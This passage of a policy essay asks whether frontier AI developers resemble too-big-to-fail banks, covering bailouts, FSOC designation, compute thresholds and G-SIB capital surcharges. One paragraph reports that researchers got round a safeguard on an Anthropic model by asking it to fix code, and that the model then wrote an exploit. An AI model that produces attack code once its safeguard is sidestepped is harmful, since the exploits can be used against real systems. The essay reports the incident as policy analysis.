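President Trump's intervention at Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is the best evidence that the current government would act to stop a fall in AI shares. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over a personal scandal that also raised questions about possible breaches of export controls. Nvidia lost $1.5 trillion in market value in under two weeks. Trump then pressed the board to reinstate Huang. The board did so, and on 23 November the company regained $952 billion, the largest one-day gain on record for a US company, according to Common Dreams (2026). Zachary Basu, a reporter at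 Axios, called the intervention "a de facto bailout of the AI industry".

"Bailout" is a loose description, because Nvidia wasn't short of money and the government didn't put any in. Nvidia also sells chips rather than access to frontier models. But the episode fits Leicht's observation that Trump takes political pride in a rising stock market. Trump had personal motives too, since he is a friend of Huang and, according to Common Dreams, made up to $15 million on his Nvidia holdings that day.

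Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a covert bailout is already under way. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, which prop up a distressed business through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their main example is a bill the Senate passed in November 2026. It would require electricity companies to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that data centres will repay the cost of new infrastructure, but it wouldn't make the data centres pay upfront. If their owners went bankrupt, households could end up paying instead.

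That would be a transfer from households to the industry, but calling it a bailout is a stretch, because Block's category covers businesses in distress and the industry was still raising record sums when the Senate voted. Lenders can also learn little from the bill about whether the government would save a particular developer.

The interest lenders charge is better evidence of whether they expect a rescue than anything politicians have said. A company with an implicit guarantee should pay less interest than equally rated companies, but Realtid reports that the extra interest big technology companies pay has grown compared with equally rated companies, especially on long-term debt. The Next Web says the price of insuring against a default by Nvidia has reached a record. Lenders might charge even more if they had no hope of a rescue, so these prices don't prove that they expect none. But AI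 companies don't seem to be getting the discount that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had.

The government therefore looks unlikely at present to rescue a single developer. Its response to a crash across the whole industry is harder to predict, because it would be weighing the savings of millions of shareholders. According to JPMorgan, AI-linked companies make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

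### Whether losing the service would disrupt the economy

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). For a company that size, $100,000 is roughly the cost of one employee. Claude is therefore widely used among these companies, but we can't conclude from this figure that they would struggle without it.

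Heavier use is less common but growing fast. Hindustan Times reports that about 250 customers spend $10 million or more a year. The Indian Express reports that by September, customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then, including those who had cut back or left.

AI developers are easier to replace than banks in one important way. A bank's knowledge of its borrowers takes years to rebuild, whereas a business that loses access to Claude can send the same request to a model from OpenAI or Google. The business would have to check that the new model works with its software, which might take an afternoon for a chatbot and months for a system that handles medical records. If a large developer suddenly shut down, its rivals would also need enough spare computing power to serve its customers.

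The US government carried out something like a test of this in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got round a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. By Anthropic's account, they had simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It identified weaknesses that an attacker could use, and in one case wrote a program to exploit them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then placed Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, under export controls, which legally limit what companies can supply to foreigners. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious but had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access about two weeks later, after negotiating with the government.

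TechCentral's account of the episode doesn't report what customers did in the meantime, so it doesn't show how hard the models were to replace. Even with that information, the episode would be a weak test, because the order named only two models and customers had had only a few days to build on them. A similar order against a model that businesses had relied on for a year would be a much better test.

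Being able to switch also doesn't help if a fault does its damage before anyone notices. An ECB paper similarly finds that banks and asset managers that use AI for different tasks can still share the same risks if they rely on the same few providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve System writing in a personal capacity, develop the idea mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study AI agents, which take actions such as moving money or changing code rather than only giving answers. As a simplified example of their main result, suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that has a 1 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake in a given year.

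- If the mistakes are independent, about 10 firms suffer one each year, and more than 25 almost never do. The other firms can absorb the damage.
- If every agent runs on the same model and the mistake comes from a flaw in that model, then in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year all 1,000 firms suffer at once.

The average is 10 firms a year in both cases, so a firm that looks only at its own risk sees no difference. Adding more firms doesn't spread the risk if they all use the same model. With 10,000 firms, the bad year affects all 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents can fail together even without a shared flaw, if they copy one another and do so more under stress.

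Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the worst case and that firms have to limit their dependence on any single AI model beforehand. The conclusion is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. Even there, it depends heavily on the assumption that a reviewer can't intercept the action in time, which wouldn't hold at a bank that requires a person to approve large transfers. They also say that their numbers are illustrative and that they haven't calibrated their model to real use. Their paper explains why heavy reliance on one AI model would be dangerous, but it doesn't show how close the economy is to that point.

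The shared-fault problem has little to do with a developer's finances. It depends more on how many firms build the same model into their software and whether they use other models too, so a small company could cause it and a $2 trillion company might not. The evidence so far suggests that losing a major developer's service for a few weeks would be costly for some businesses, but nobody has shown that it would disrupt the whole economy. That could change quickly if customers keep increasing their spending at the recent rate.

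### Whether a developer's weight already deters regulators

The Fable 5 order is strong evidence that the government doesn't hold back from acting against one of the world's leading AI developers. It acted within days, even though the order could affect customers abroad. Critics worried that the government was too willing to act, and the R Street Institute warned that officials could now use export controls against any AI company that became inconvenient.

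Nvidia's treatment suggests the opposite. Common Dreams reports that Trump heavily implied that Jensen Huang would be safe from prosecution over possible export-control violations. A source told Axios that people close to the president had reasoned that "Jensen is too big to fail". That is more explicit than anything Attorney General Holder said about HSBC, although it comes from an anonymous source. If the reports are accurate, the government that used export controls against Anthropic in June was ready to overlook Nvidia's possible breaches of them in November.

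Nvidia's size could explain the difference, since it made up 8 percent of the S&P 500 in October, while Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June. Political favour could also explain it, since Huang was the president's friend and Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military use of its models. Two cases aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The government has also favoured AI companies in ways that don't depend on any firm's size. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer list several, including a White House request on 12 November that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. But Trump has openly opposed strict regulation of AI, and an official who thinks rules are harmful can avoid writing them without fearing a company's collapse. The same was true of bank supervisors who trusted markets before 2008.

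Public share ownership may make regulators more cautious. The October essay in Common Dreams argued that once pension and index funds own shares in frontier developers, millions of investors will have a reason to oppose any attempt to slow development. The computing contracts add to the pressure, because a developer that paused training for six months would still owe money for most of the capacity it had booked. When Lutnick issued his order in June, the losses fell on Anthropic's private backers. If he issued the same order now, Anthropic's share price would probably fall the same day, and people with retirement savings in the company would share the loss.

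## Deciding which firms count as systemically important

A government that wanted stricter rules for the most important AI developers would first have to decide which ones those are. Congress faced the same problem with financial firms in 2010. It set a size threshold for banks and created a council to pick other firms one at a time.

### A line for banks and a council for other firms

The Dodd-Frank Act automatically applied stricter rules to every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets, until Congress raised the threshold in 2018. Regulators didn't have to show that a particular bank was dangerous, and a bank above the threshold had little to challenge in court.

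A bank could, however, choose to stay below the $50 billion threshold. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under it for years, partly by selling loans it had made, and grew past it in 2018. Congress had anticipated that firms might also try to escape supervision by giving up their banks. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, for example, had become bank holding companies during the panic of 2008 and could have changed back. Under a clause nicknamed the Hotel California provision, a large bank holding company that took rescue money stays under Federal Reserve supervision even if it gives up its bank.

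Size is a worse guide to systemic importance outside banking. A fund manager may manage $1 trillion that belongs to its clients, who bear any losses. The hedge fund LTCM alarmed officials with $125 billion in assets. So Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) the job of judging other financial firms case by case.

FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) describes two alternative legal grounds for designating a company. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is that the nature, size, concentration or interconnectedness of its activities could pose such a threat, even if the company is financially healthy. The second ground is closer to the harm a solvent AI developer could do, but FSOC based all its designations on the first.

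The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can designate a company as systemically important only if two-thirds of its voting members agree (seven, if all ten seats are filled), including the Treasury secretary, who chairs it. The company gets written notice and has 30 days to ask for a hearing. If FSOC goes ahead, the company has 30 days to sue in a federal district court, which can cancel the designation if it finds the decision "arbitrary and capricious" (roughly, badly reasoned). FSOC must review each designation every year.

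FSOC couldn't use this power on an AI developer, because it applies only to companies with at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets tied to financial activities. FSOC can study risks from outside finance, and it has a working group on AI, but designating a company like Anthropic would take a new law.

### What became of the four designated firms

FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. None of them is still designated, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

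General Electric announced in 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital, its lending arm, and FSOC lifted GE Capital's designation in June 2016. By then GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing. GE had other reasons to leave finance, so designation was not the only cause. But the law's supporters had hoped for roughly this outcome, in which a company escapes the rules by becoming less dangerous.

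FSOC designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, as systemically important in December 2014 by nine votes to one. It reasoned that if MetLife got into trouble, its trading partners would lose money and MetLife might have to sell assets fast enough to disrupt markets. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation for three reasons.

She found that FSOC had departed from its own policy without admitting it. In 2012 it had promised to examine both how vulnerable a company was to distress and how much harm that distress would do. With MetLife it assumed the distress and examined only the harm. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and explain it.

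FSOC had also assumed that other firms would suffer large losses. It added up what they had at stake in MetLife but never estimated how much of that they would lose or how the losses would destabilise markets.

Finally, Collyer faulted FSOC for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. MetLife had argued that the cost might even make the company more likely to get into financial trouble. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in a case about power-plant pollution, that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" normally has to weigh the cost, and Collyer applied the same principle to FSOC.

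FSOC appealed but dropped the case after Donald Trump became president, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning. FSOC had released AIG in 2017, when the insurer had about half its pre-crisis assets. It released Prudential in 2018 even though the company had grown since its designation, so that decision mostly reflected a change in FSOC's view.

Collyer's point about vulnerability is hard to reconcile with the idea of systemic importance, which deliberately excludes the likelihood of failure. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion, and it has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in any year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If designation would halve the chance of failure, it is worth $500 million a year, and if it would cost $600 million a year, FSOC should not designate the company. But if the true chance is 0.2 percent, designation is worth $1 billion a year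 and FSOC should designate it. Nobody can tell whether a company that has never failed has a 0.1 or a 0.2 percent chance of failing. The chance that a new AI model has a disastrous flaw would be even harder to estimate, because there is much less history to go on.

### Guidance that changes with the president

FSOC publishes guidance on how it will use its power. The guidance isn't binding law, but the MetLife case showed that a company can hold FSOC to it. Republican and Democratic presidents have wanted different versions.

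In 2019, under Trump, FSOC committed to an "activities-based approach". It would first look for risky products and practices across the whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and it would consider designating a company only if that failed. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely a company was to get into distress. In 2023, under Joe Biden, it withdrew all three commitments. In March 2026, under Trump again, it voted unanimously to propose bringing them back.

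The 2026 proposal would also raise the level of harm that FSOC must foresee. Damage to the broader economy would have to be "severe", whereas the 2023 test was whether a company's troubles could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. FSOC would tell a company early how it could avoid designation, and would generally expect the company or its regulators to fix the problem within 180 days. *Back to the Future* (2026), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, concludes that designation would more clearly be a last resort.

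FSOC argues that designating one company distorts competition, because its rivals can sell the same product without the same costs. It also concedes that starting with activities and weighing costs could delay action against a threat that designation would handle better. Opponents have stressed the second point more. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other groups joined, objects that the changes would make it harder to designate firms that endanger the financial system. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) says insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms would benefit.

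The proposal doesn't appear to be final. FSOC was still working on it in July 2026, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that FSOC voted on a budget and on minutes in September, but mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 guidance applies until FSOC adopts a replacement.

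The wording of the guidance may matter less than either side thinks. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024, including the pandemic panic of 2020 and several months under the looser 2023 guidance. FSOC selected no companies for designation in that time. Its designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met. The inspectors suggested changing the committee's charter to require meetings only when FSOC had a company to review.

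The list of G-SIBs has lasted much better than FSOC's designations. The Financial Stability Board scores banks every year on a published set of measures, and its latest list, from November 2026, has the same members as the year before, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). FSOC has to build a new case for every company, defend it in court and keep the support of seven officials.

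### Counting computation

The main AI laws so far use fixed numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It defines these as models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

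A provider whose model crosses that line has to notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also add a model below the line, based on criteria in an annex to the act that include the model's size, its test results and how many businesses and people use it. This arrangement is better for a regulator than FSOC's because a provider above the line has to justify why its model should be left out, whereas FSOC had to justify designating MetLife.

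The EU threshold is based on training computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A common rule of thumb estimates this computation by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training text), and then by six. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10²⁵. V3 did better than Llama on most tasks in DeepSeek's own tests, yet the presumption applied only to Llama.

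*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) says that gains in efficiency and in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, were already undermining the threshold before the EU had properly applied it. The paper reports that the threshold is under review. The Commission can change it without a new law, but raising it would let efficient models escape, and lowering it would bring in more models that are no longer close to the frontier.

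Hacker and colleagues' deeper objection is to how the AI Act defines systemic risk. In finance, this risk comes mainly from the connections between firms, but the Act ties it to the capabilities of single models, and only the most advanced ones. They point out that a smaller model built into critical infrastructure could do widespread damage, while a huge model with few users might do little. They also describe failures that involve several models at once, such as when models that share training data make the same mistake, which no list of individual models would capture.

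This is a fair criticism of the term "systemic risk", but less so of the rule itself. If the aim is to find models that could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, capability is the right criterion, because a model with few users can still be dangerous. But the EU's term describes a different problem from the one the rule mostly addresses, so a government that used the category to find developers whose loss would hurt the economy would often pick the wrong ones.

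Some American states set thresholds for both computation and revenue. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its fuller duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds and puts a new oversight office inside the state department that supervises banks and insurers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the Californian law, add Illinois to the states with similar frameworks. They treat which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle as it implements the law.

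The revenue test spares start-ups, which can't easily afford a compliance department. But because it uses past revenue, a laboratory with rich investors could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the fuller duties until a year after its sales took off.

Three invented companies show how far apart the possible tests are:

| | Above the EU's 10²⁵ line? | "Large" developer in California? | Serious disruption if its service stopped? |
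|---|---|---|---|
| A new laboratory whose model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has few customers | Yes | No | No |
| A software company whose 5 × 10²⁴ model runs in thousands of hospitals | No | No | Yes |
| A developer with $10 billion in revenue, a 2 × 10²⁶ model and customers who could switch within a day | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

### Counting who depends on the firm

Some laws do have regulators assess how much firms depend on a supplier, but only when those firms are financial. Since 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let regulators designate technology suppliers that are critical to banks, insurers and investment firms. They consider how many financial firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, whether they use it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. Regulators get this information from the financial firms, which must each keep a register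 of their technology contracts and submit it.

The first EU list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three companies that also develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on it, though banks may still have been using their models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has its contract with Amazon, so a regulator who counted only direct contracts would miss Anthropic.

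Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any suppliers. In July 2026 an independent plan for the Treasury recommended speeding up the regime to include critical AI and cloud providers, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-Up* (2026).

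In *Systemically Important Technology*, a 2023 Texas Law Review article, Kevin Werbach and David Zaring proposed extending the idea to the whole economy. A Technology Stability Oversight Council, modelled on FSOC, would bring together the federal agencies that deal with technology and designate "systemically important network institutions" by criteria such as size, interconnectedness and how easily customers could find a substitute.

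Werbach and Zaring argue that a technology company can matter far more than its size suggests. Their example is Zoom, which had about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021, while much of the world's office work and schooling ran on its video-call software. But deciding whether Zoom was systemically important would have been hard. Werbach and Zaring list four rival products that people could have used instead, and it isn't clear whether a week without Zoom would have been a disaster or a nuisance. A council that designated Zoom would have had to prove its case with estimates, the issue on which FSOC lost to MetLife.

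Such a council would at least be looking for the right thing. It could avoid some of FSOC's trouble if Congress wrote into the law a few measurable criteria for presuming a developer important. For example, a developer might be presumed important if hospitals, banks or power companies used its models for critical work and more than a set number of them couldn't switch within a week. The developer could challenge the presumption but would have to bring the evidence. The government would need registers like the EU's from industries outside finance, which would take time to build. Customers might also be wrong about how fast they could switch, so regulators would have to ask some of them to try.

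### Regulating the activity instead

A government could also regulate how people use AI instead of regulating its developers. It might require any bank that lets an AI agent move large sums to have a person approve each transfer, whichever company made the model. FSOC favors activity-based rules in general because they treat competitors alike and leave less room for risk to move to firms outside the rules. Such rules would also have covered the small investment vehicles of 2007, and firms could not avoid them by staying just below a size limit.

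However, activity rules don't address concentration. Every bank could follow the rule on transfers and still use the same model to screen customers for fraud, so one flaw could affect them all. A regulator could limit how much a bank relies on any one model, but it can't fix the model by regulating banks, so someone would need authority over the developer.

FSOC's version of the approach also depends on having a regulator to which it can refer a problem. In its 2019 guidance, FSOC said it might designate a company in rare cases, such as when a risk falls outside every regulator's authority. That situation would be the usual one in AI, because the United States has no federal regulator for general-purpose AI models. Activity rules would work best where a strong regulator already supervises AI developers' customers, as in banking or medicine.

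### Whether designation advertises a guarantee

Critics of designation have long argued that lenders will treat it as a list of firms the government will rescue. They can point to 1984, when shares in the banks that investors thought were too big to fail did better than expected. But FSOC's four companies, unlike those banks, got new duties along with the label, and two of them went to great trouble to get rid of it. MetLife would have had less reason to sue if the label had let it borrow much more cheaply. Its lawsuit shows that it thought the duties would cost more than any guarantee was worth, though lenders may still have seen some guarantee.

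If the interest rate a designated company pays fell, FSOC couldn't easily tell whether lenders thought the company had become safer or were now surer of a rescue. Sullivan & Cromwell note that under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would count it as a benefit if stricter supervision let a company borrow more cheaply. It would also count the loss of any too-big-to-fail subsidy as a benefit, even though that would make borrowing more expensive.

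The objection is stronger for AI developers in one respect. Lenders already expected the government to rescue large banks, so naming those banks did little to change their expectations. Lenders don't seem to expect rescues of AI developers, and an official list could lead them to. The risk would be smaller if designation brought duties unrelated to money, such as testing models and helping customers prepare for an outage. Imposing those duties doesn't entitle a developer to a loan, and Congress could say so in the law. Designation didn't give MetLife a right to borrow from the Federal Reserve either.

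FSOC's history suggests that designation puts leading firms at a disadvantage, although critics also complain that it protects them. Companies objected to FSOC's 2012 guidance on the grounds that rivals without the label could undercut those with it. Rules protect incumbents when they apply to everyone and cost about the same for a small firm as for a large one. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

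That is a problem for the plan that Representative Pramila Jayapal released on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a federal charter, as a national bank does. Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would handle the rest. Companies would need to be approved again every ten years.

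Jayapal modelled her framework on the charter that every national bank needs, rather than on the extra rules for the few banks whose failure could bring down others. Her $1 billion threshold is about one two-thousandth of Anthropic's value when it listed, so it would put many ordinary start-ups in the same class as the largest developers. Market value is also unstable, and a company could cross the threshold because investors were excited that month. If Congress voted on each large company, those companies would have a strong incentive to lobby its members. Among other things, the framework would also separate AI developers from cloud and chip companies, which could make it easier for new firms to compete. It isn't yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can say how many businesses would need a charter.

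## Setting a surcharge that rises with importance

Once a government has listed the important firms, it has to decide how much more to demand from each. Bank regulators demand extra capital and have an argument for how much.

### Equal expected harm

Suppose Bank A's failure would cost the economy $100 billion and Bank B's would cost $400 billion. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year from A and $4 billion from B. Because B's failure would do four times the harm, a regulator should make B a quarter as likely to fail as A, cutting its chance of failing to 0.25 percent a year so that the two expected losses match.

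The harder step is to work out how much capital that takes. In the Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, published in 2015, staff started from the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest US bank holding companies between 1987 and 2014. They measured each result as a percentage of risk-weighted assets and fitted a curve to the worst 5 percent. The curve gives these chances of a very bad year:

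| Loss in one year, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Chance |
|---|---|
| 4.4% or more | 1 in 100 |
| 5.9% or more | 1 in 200 |
| 7.4% or more | 1 in 400 |

Every extra 1.5 percentage points of loss is half as likely. So a bank with just enough capital to survive a loss of 4.4 percent needs about 3 points more to cut its chance of failing from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400. On this curve it doesn't matter how much capital the bank started with, because another 1.5 points always halves the chance. The general formula is:

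surcharge in percentage points = 2.18 × ln(harm from this bank's failure ÷ harm from the reference bank's failure)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time the ratio doubles. The reference bank is a large bank that isn't quite important enough to need a surcharge.

The choice of reference bank affects the surcharge more than any of the statistics do. If the Federal Reserve had compared JPMorgan with a typical bank with $50 billion in assets, the international scoring method would have given JPMorgan a surcharge of 9.6–12.4 percent. The Fed instead chose a hypothetical bank exactly on the line between important and unimportant, which lowered the surcharge to 2.5–3.2 percent. It drew the line there for reasons outside the formula, including consistency with other countries.

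The data had problems too. Government rescues had prevented some of the worst losses in 2008, and a bank that failed dropped out of the sample before its final losses counted. Both made large losses look rarer than they would be without rescues. New rules had made banks safer since the crisis, which biased the data in the other direction. The Fed assumed that these errors roughly cancelled out but conceded that it couldn't measure them.

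Fed staff had considered weighing all the social costs and benefits of a surcharge instead, but concluded that they couldn't estimate these precisely enough for individual banks. The equal-harm method needs less information. A regulator can use it to work out how much safer Bank B should be than Bank A, but not how safe Bank A should be.

The Federal Reserve also argued that a surcharge encourages a bank to become less systemically important and may offset the cheap borrowing that comes with an implicit guarantee.

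### The Basel score

To use the formula, a regulator needs a number for the harm each bank's failure would do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international standards, sets out a method for producing one in *Global systemically important banks*. The score combines five categories, each worth 20 percent. The Committee deliberately leaves out how likely a bank is to fail.

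A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a large sample of the world's biggest banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures, for example, scores 300 for size. Where a category has several measures, the Committee averages them. Here is an invented bank:

| Category | Main measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 500 |
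| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | 400 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, underwriting | 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 400 |
| **Average** | | **420** |

The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* converts the average into a surcharge:

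| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The invented bank's score of 420 puts it in the 2.0 percent bucket. With $1.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $36 billion of extra capital. The Fed's formula, with the reference bank at 130, would give about 2.6 percent, or $10 billion more. The buckets therefore don't strictly follow the equal-harm argument. The Fed also wanted simple steps that wouldn't change a bank's surcharge every time its business changed slightly.

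A bank that falls short of its surcharge can stay open, but it must agree a plan with its supervisor to rebuild its capital. Its dividends are limited until the capital is rebuilt.

The substitutability score in the example is 500, the maximum. The Committee capped it because the category was having more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or safekeeping. If the invented bank's uncapped substitutability score were 900, its average without the cap would be 500 and its surcharge would be 2.5 percent.

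The Committee deliberately left the 3.5 percent bucket empty when it created it. Without it, a bank in the highest occupied bucket could keep growing without facing a higher surcharge. The step up to the empty bucket is twice as large as the others, so a bank with $1.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $18 billion of capital if its score rose from 529 to 530. If a bank enters the bucket, the Committee will add another above it at 4.5 percent. JPMorgan, which has the highest surcharge on the international list, is still at 2.5 percent. That is consistent with the empty bucket working as a deterrent, but JPMorgan might have stayed below it anyway.

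### The American second method

American G-SIBs calculate their score in two ways and must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Method 1 is essentially the Basel score. Method 2 replaces substitutability with a measure of how much the bank relies on short-term wholesale funding, money borrowed for short periods from investors and other firms rather than from ordinary depositors. Such lenders pulled their money from Continental Illinois in 1984 and from the investment banks in 2008, so the measure covers a danger that the Basel score largely leaves out.

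Method 2 usually gives the higher surcharge. In 2015, the Fed estimated that JPMorgan scored 473 under method 1, for a surcharge of 2.5 percent, and 857 under method 2, for a surcharge of 4.5 percent. The gap was partly the Fed's choice, because it set the reference bank near the bottom of the plausible range for method 2 and near the top for method 1. It argued that wholesale funding spreads trouble especially fast and that Congress had told it to protect the US financial system.

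The methods also respond differently to growth. If every bank in the world grows by half, method 1 scores stay the same because no bank's share changes. Most of method 2 multiplies a bank's own figures by fixed numbers, so growth raises the score. A bank might score 400 under method 2, with 80 points from wholesale funding. If inflation and economic growth raise all its figures by half, the funding part stays at 80 because it is a ratio, but the other 320 points become 480. The bank's total rises to 560 and its surcharge from 2 to 3 percent, although it is no bigger relative to the economy.

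### Window dressing and the 2026 proposal

The invented bank's score of 420 is 10 points below the next bucket, and it would need another $9 billion of capital if it crossed that line. Regulators take many of the measures on a single date, 31 December in the United States, so a bank slightly above a line in the autumn can cut some of its trading in December and rebuild it in January. This practice, called window dressing, lowers the bank's surcharge without making its failure any less harmful for most of the year. However, there is only weak statistical evidence that US banks near a threshold hold back their growth.

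In March 2026 the Fed proposed to change both the use of a single date and the effect of growth. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), which was open for comment until 18 June, contains five main changes:

- It would adjust method 2's fixed numbers for past changes in the economy and the financial system, and then update them every year for growth and inflation.
- It would measure wholesale funding in dollars instead of as a share of risk-weighted assets. Under the existing rule, a bank with $540 billion of such funding and $1.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets gets 105 points. If it replaced risky loans with safer ones and its risk-weighted assets fell to $1.5 trillion, it would get 126, although it had borrowed nothing more.
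- It would use averages over the year for some measures that banks now report for one date.
- It would make the jumps between surcharges smaller. If five steps of a tenth of a point replaced each half-point step, for example, the $9 billion jump would become five jumps of $1.8 billion.
- It would improve how the Fed measures several of the indicators.

The averages and the smaller steps both make window dressing less worthwhile. With averages, a bank would have to stay smaller all year to get the lower surcharge, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage.

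The adjustment for growth is more contentious because it lowers scores. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) that method 2 penalises banks for growing in line with the economy. It also points out that the Fed recognised this problem in 2015 and promised to re-examine the method periodically, but didn't do so until 2026.

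The Fed's formula supports the banks on this point. The surcharge depends only on the ratio between two banks' scores, so if the important bank and the reference bank both grow by half, the surcharge shouldn't change.

But that doesn't show that the existing surcharges are too high. When the Federal Reserve set them, it assumed that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm if it failed, though it said there was reason to think the harm would be more than double. Fire sales, for instance, push prices down further when the seller is larger. The Fed also chose surcharges towards the lower end of its estimated range. If it corrects the error that makes surcharges too high and leaves alone the ones that make them too low, the result could be less accurate. The case for updating the numbers every year from now on is stronger than the case for a lower starting point.

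The banks also argue that a higher surcharge can make credit scarcer or more expensive, because capital is an expensive way to fund loans. *Five Questions for the Federal Reserve on the GSIB Surcharge*, by the Financial Services Forum and another bank trade group, makes this argument and says that the eight American G-SIBs make 45 percent of bank loans to businesses and households. Scarcer or more expensive credit is a real cost, but it has to be weighed against the cost of a crisis, and the Fed had already decided in 2015 that it couldn't compare the two precisely.

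### What could do the work of capital

A bank's capital pays for losses and, by doing so, keeps the bank from failing. The surcharge depends on that link.

Capital makes an AI developer less likely to go bankrupt but doesn't make its models safer, so a regulator has to deal with paying for harm separately from reducing the risk of it.

There are three obvious ways to make sure a developer can pay. It could buy insurance, and the insurer would compensate victims up to a limit. It could post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that it would forfeit if it caused harm. Mining companies often do this to cover the cost of cleaning up a site. Or it could keep a reserve of its own.

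These arrangements can also make a developer more careful. An insurer might charge less for a model with better safeguards, and a company that could lose its bond has a reason to avoid causing harm. But the insurer needs to know how much the safeguards reduce the risk, and there have been too few AI disasters to estimate this. If the insurer charges every developer the same, insurance can create moral hazard.

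A requirement to show the ability to pay would also mainly affect companies with little money, whereas a bank surcharge most affects the most important banks. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares and could pay very large claims without insurance. A new laboratory with an equally dangerous model might have almost nothing, so its victims would be more likely to go uncompensated.

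The other group of measures includes testing models before people use them, protecting them from theft, limiting what AI agents can do without permission, and paying for safety research. These measures are closer to the surcharge's purpose, which is to make failure rarer where it would do the most damage.

### Safety research in proportion to risk

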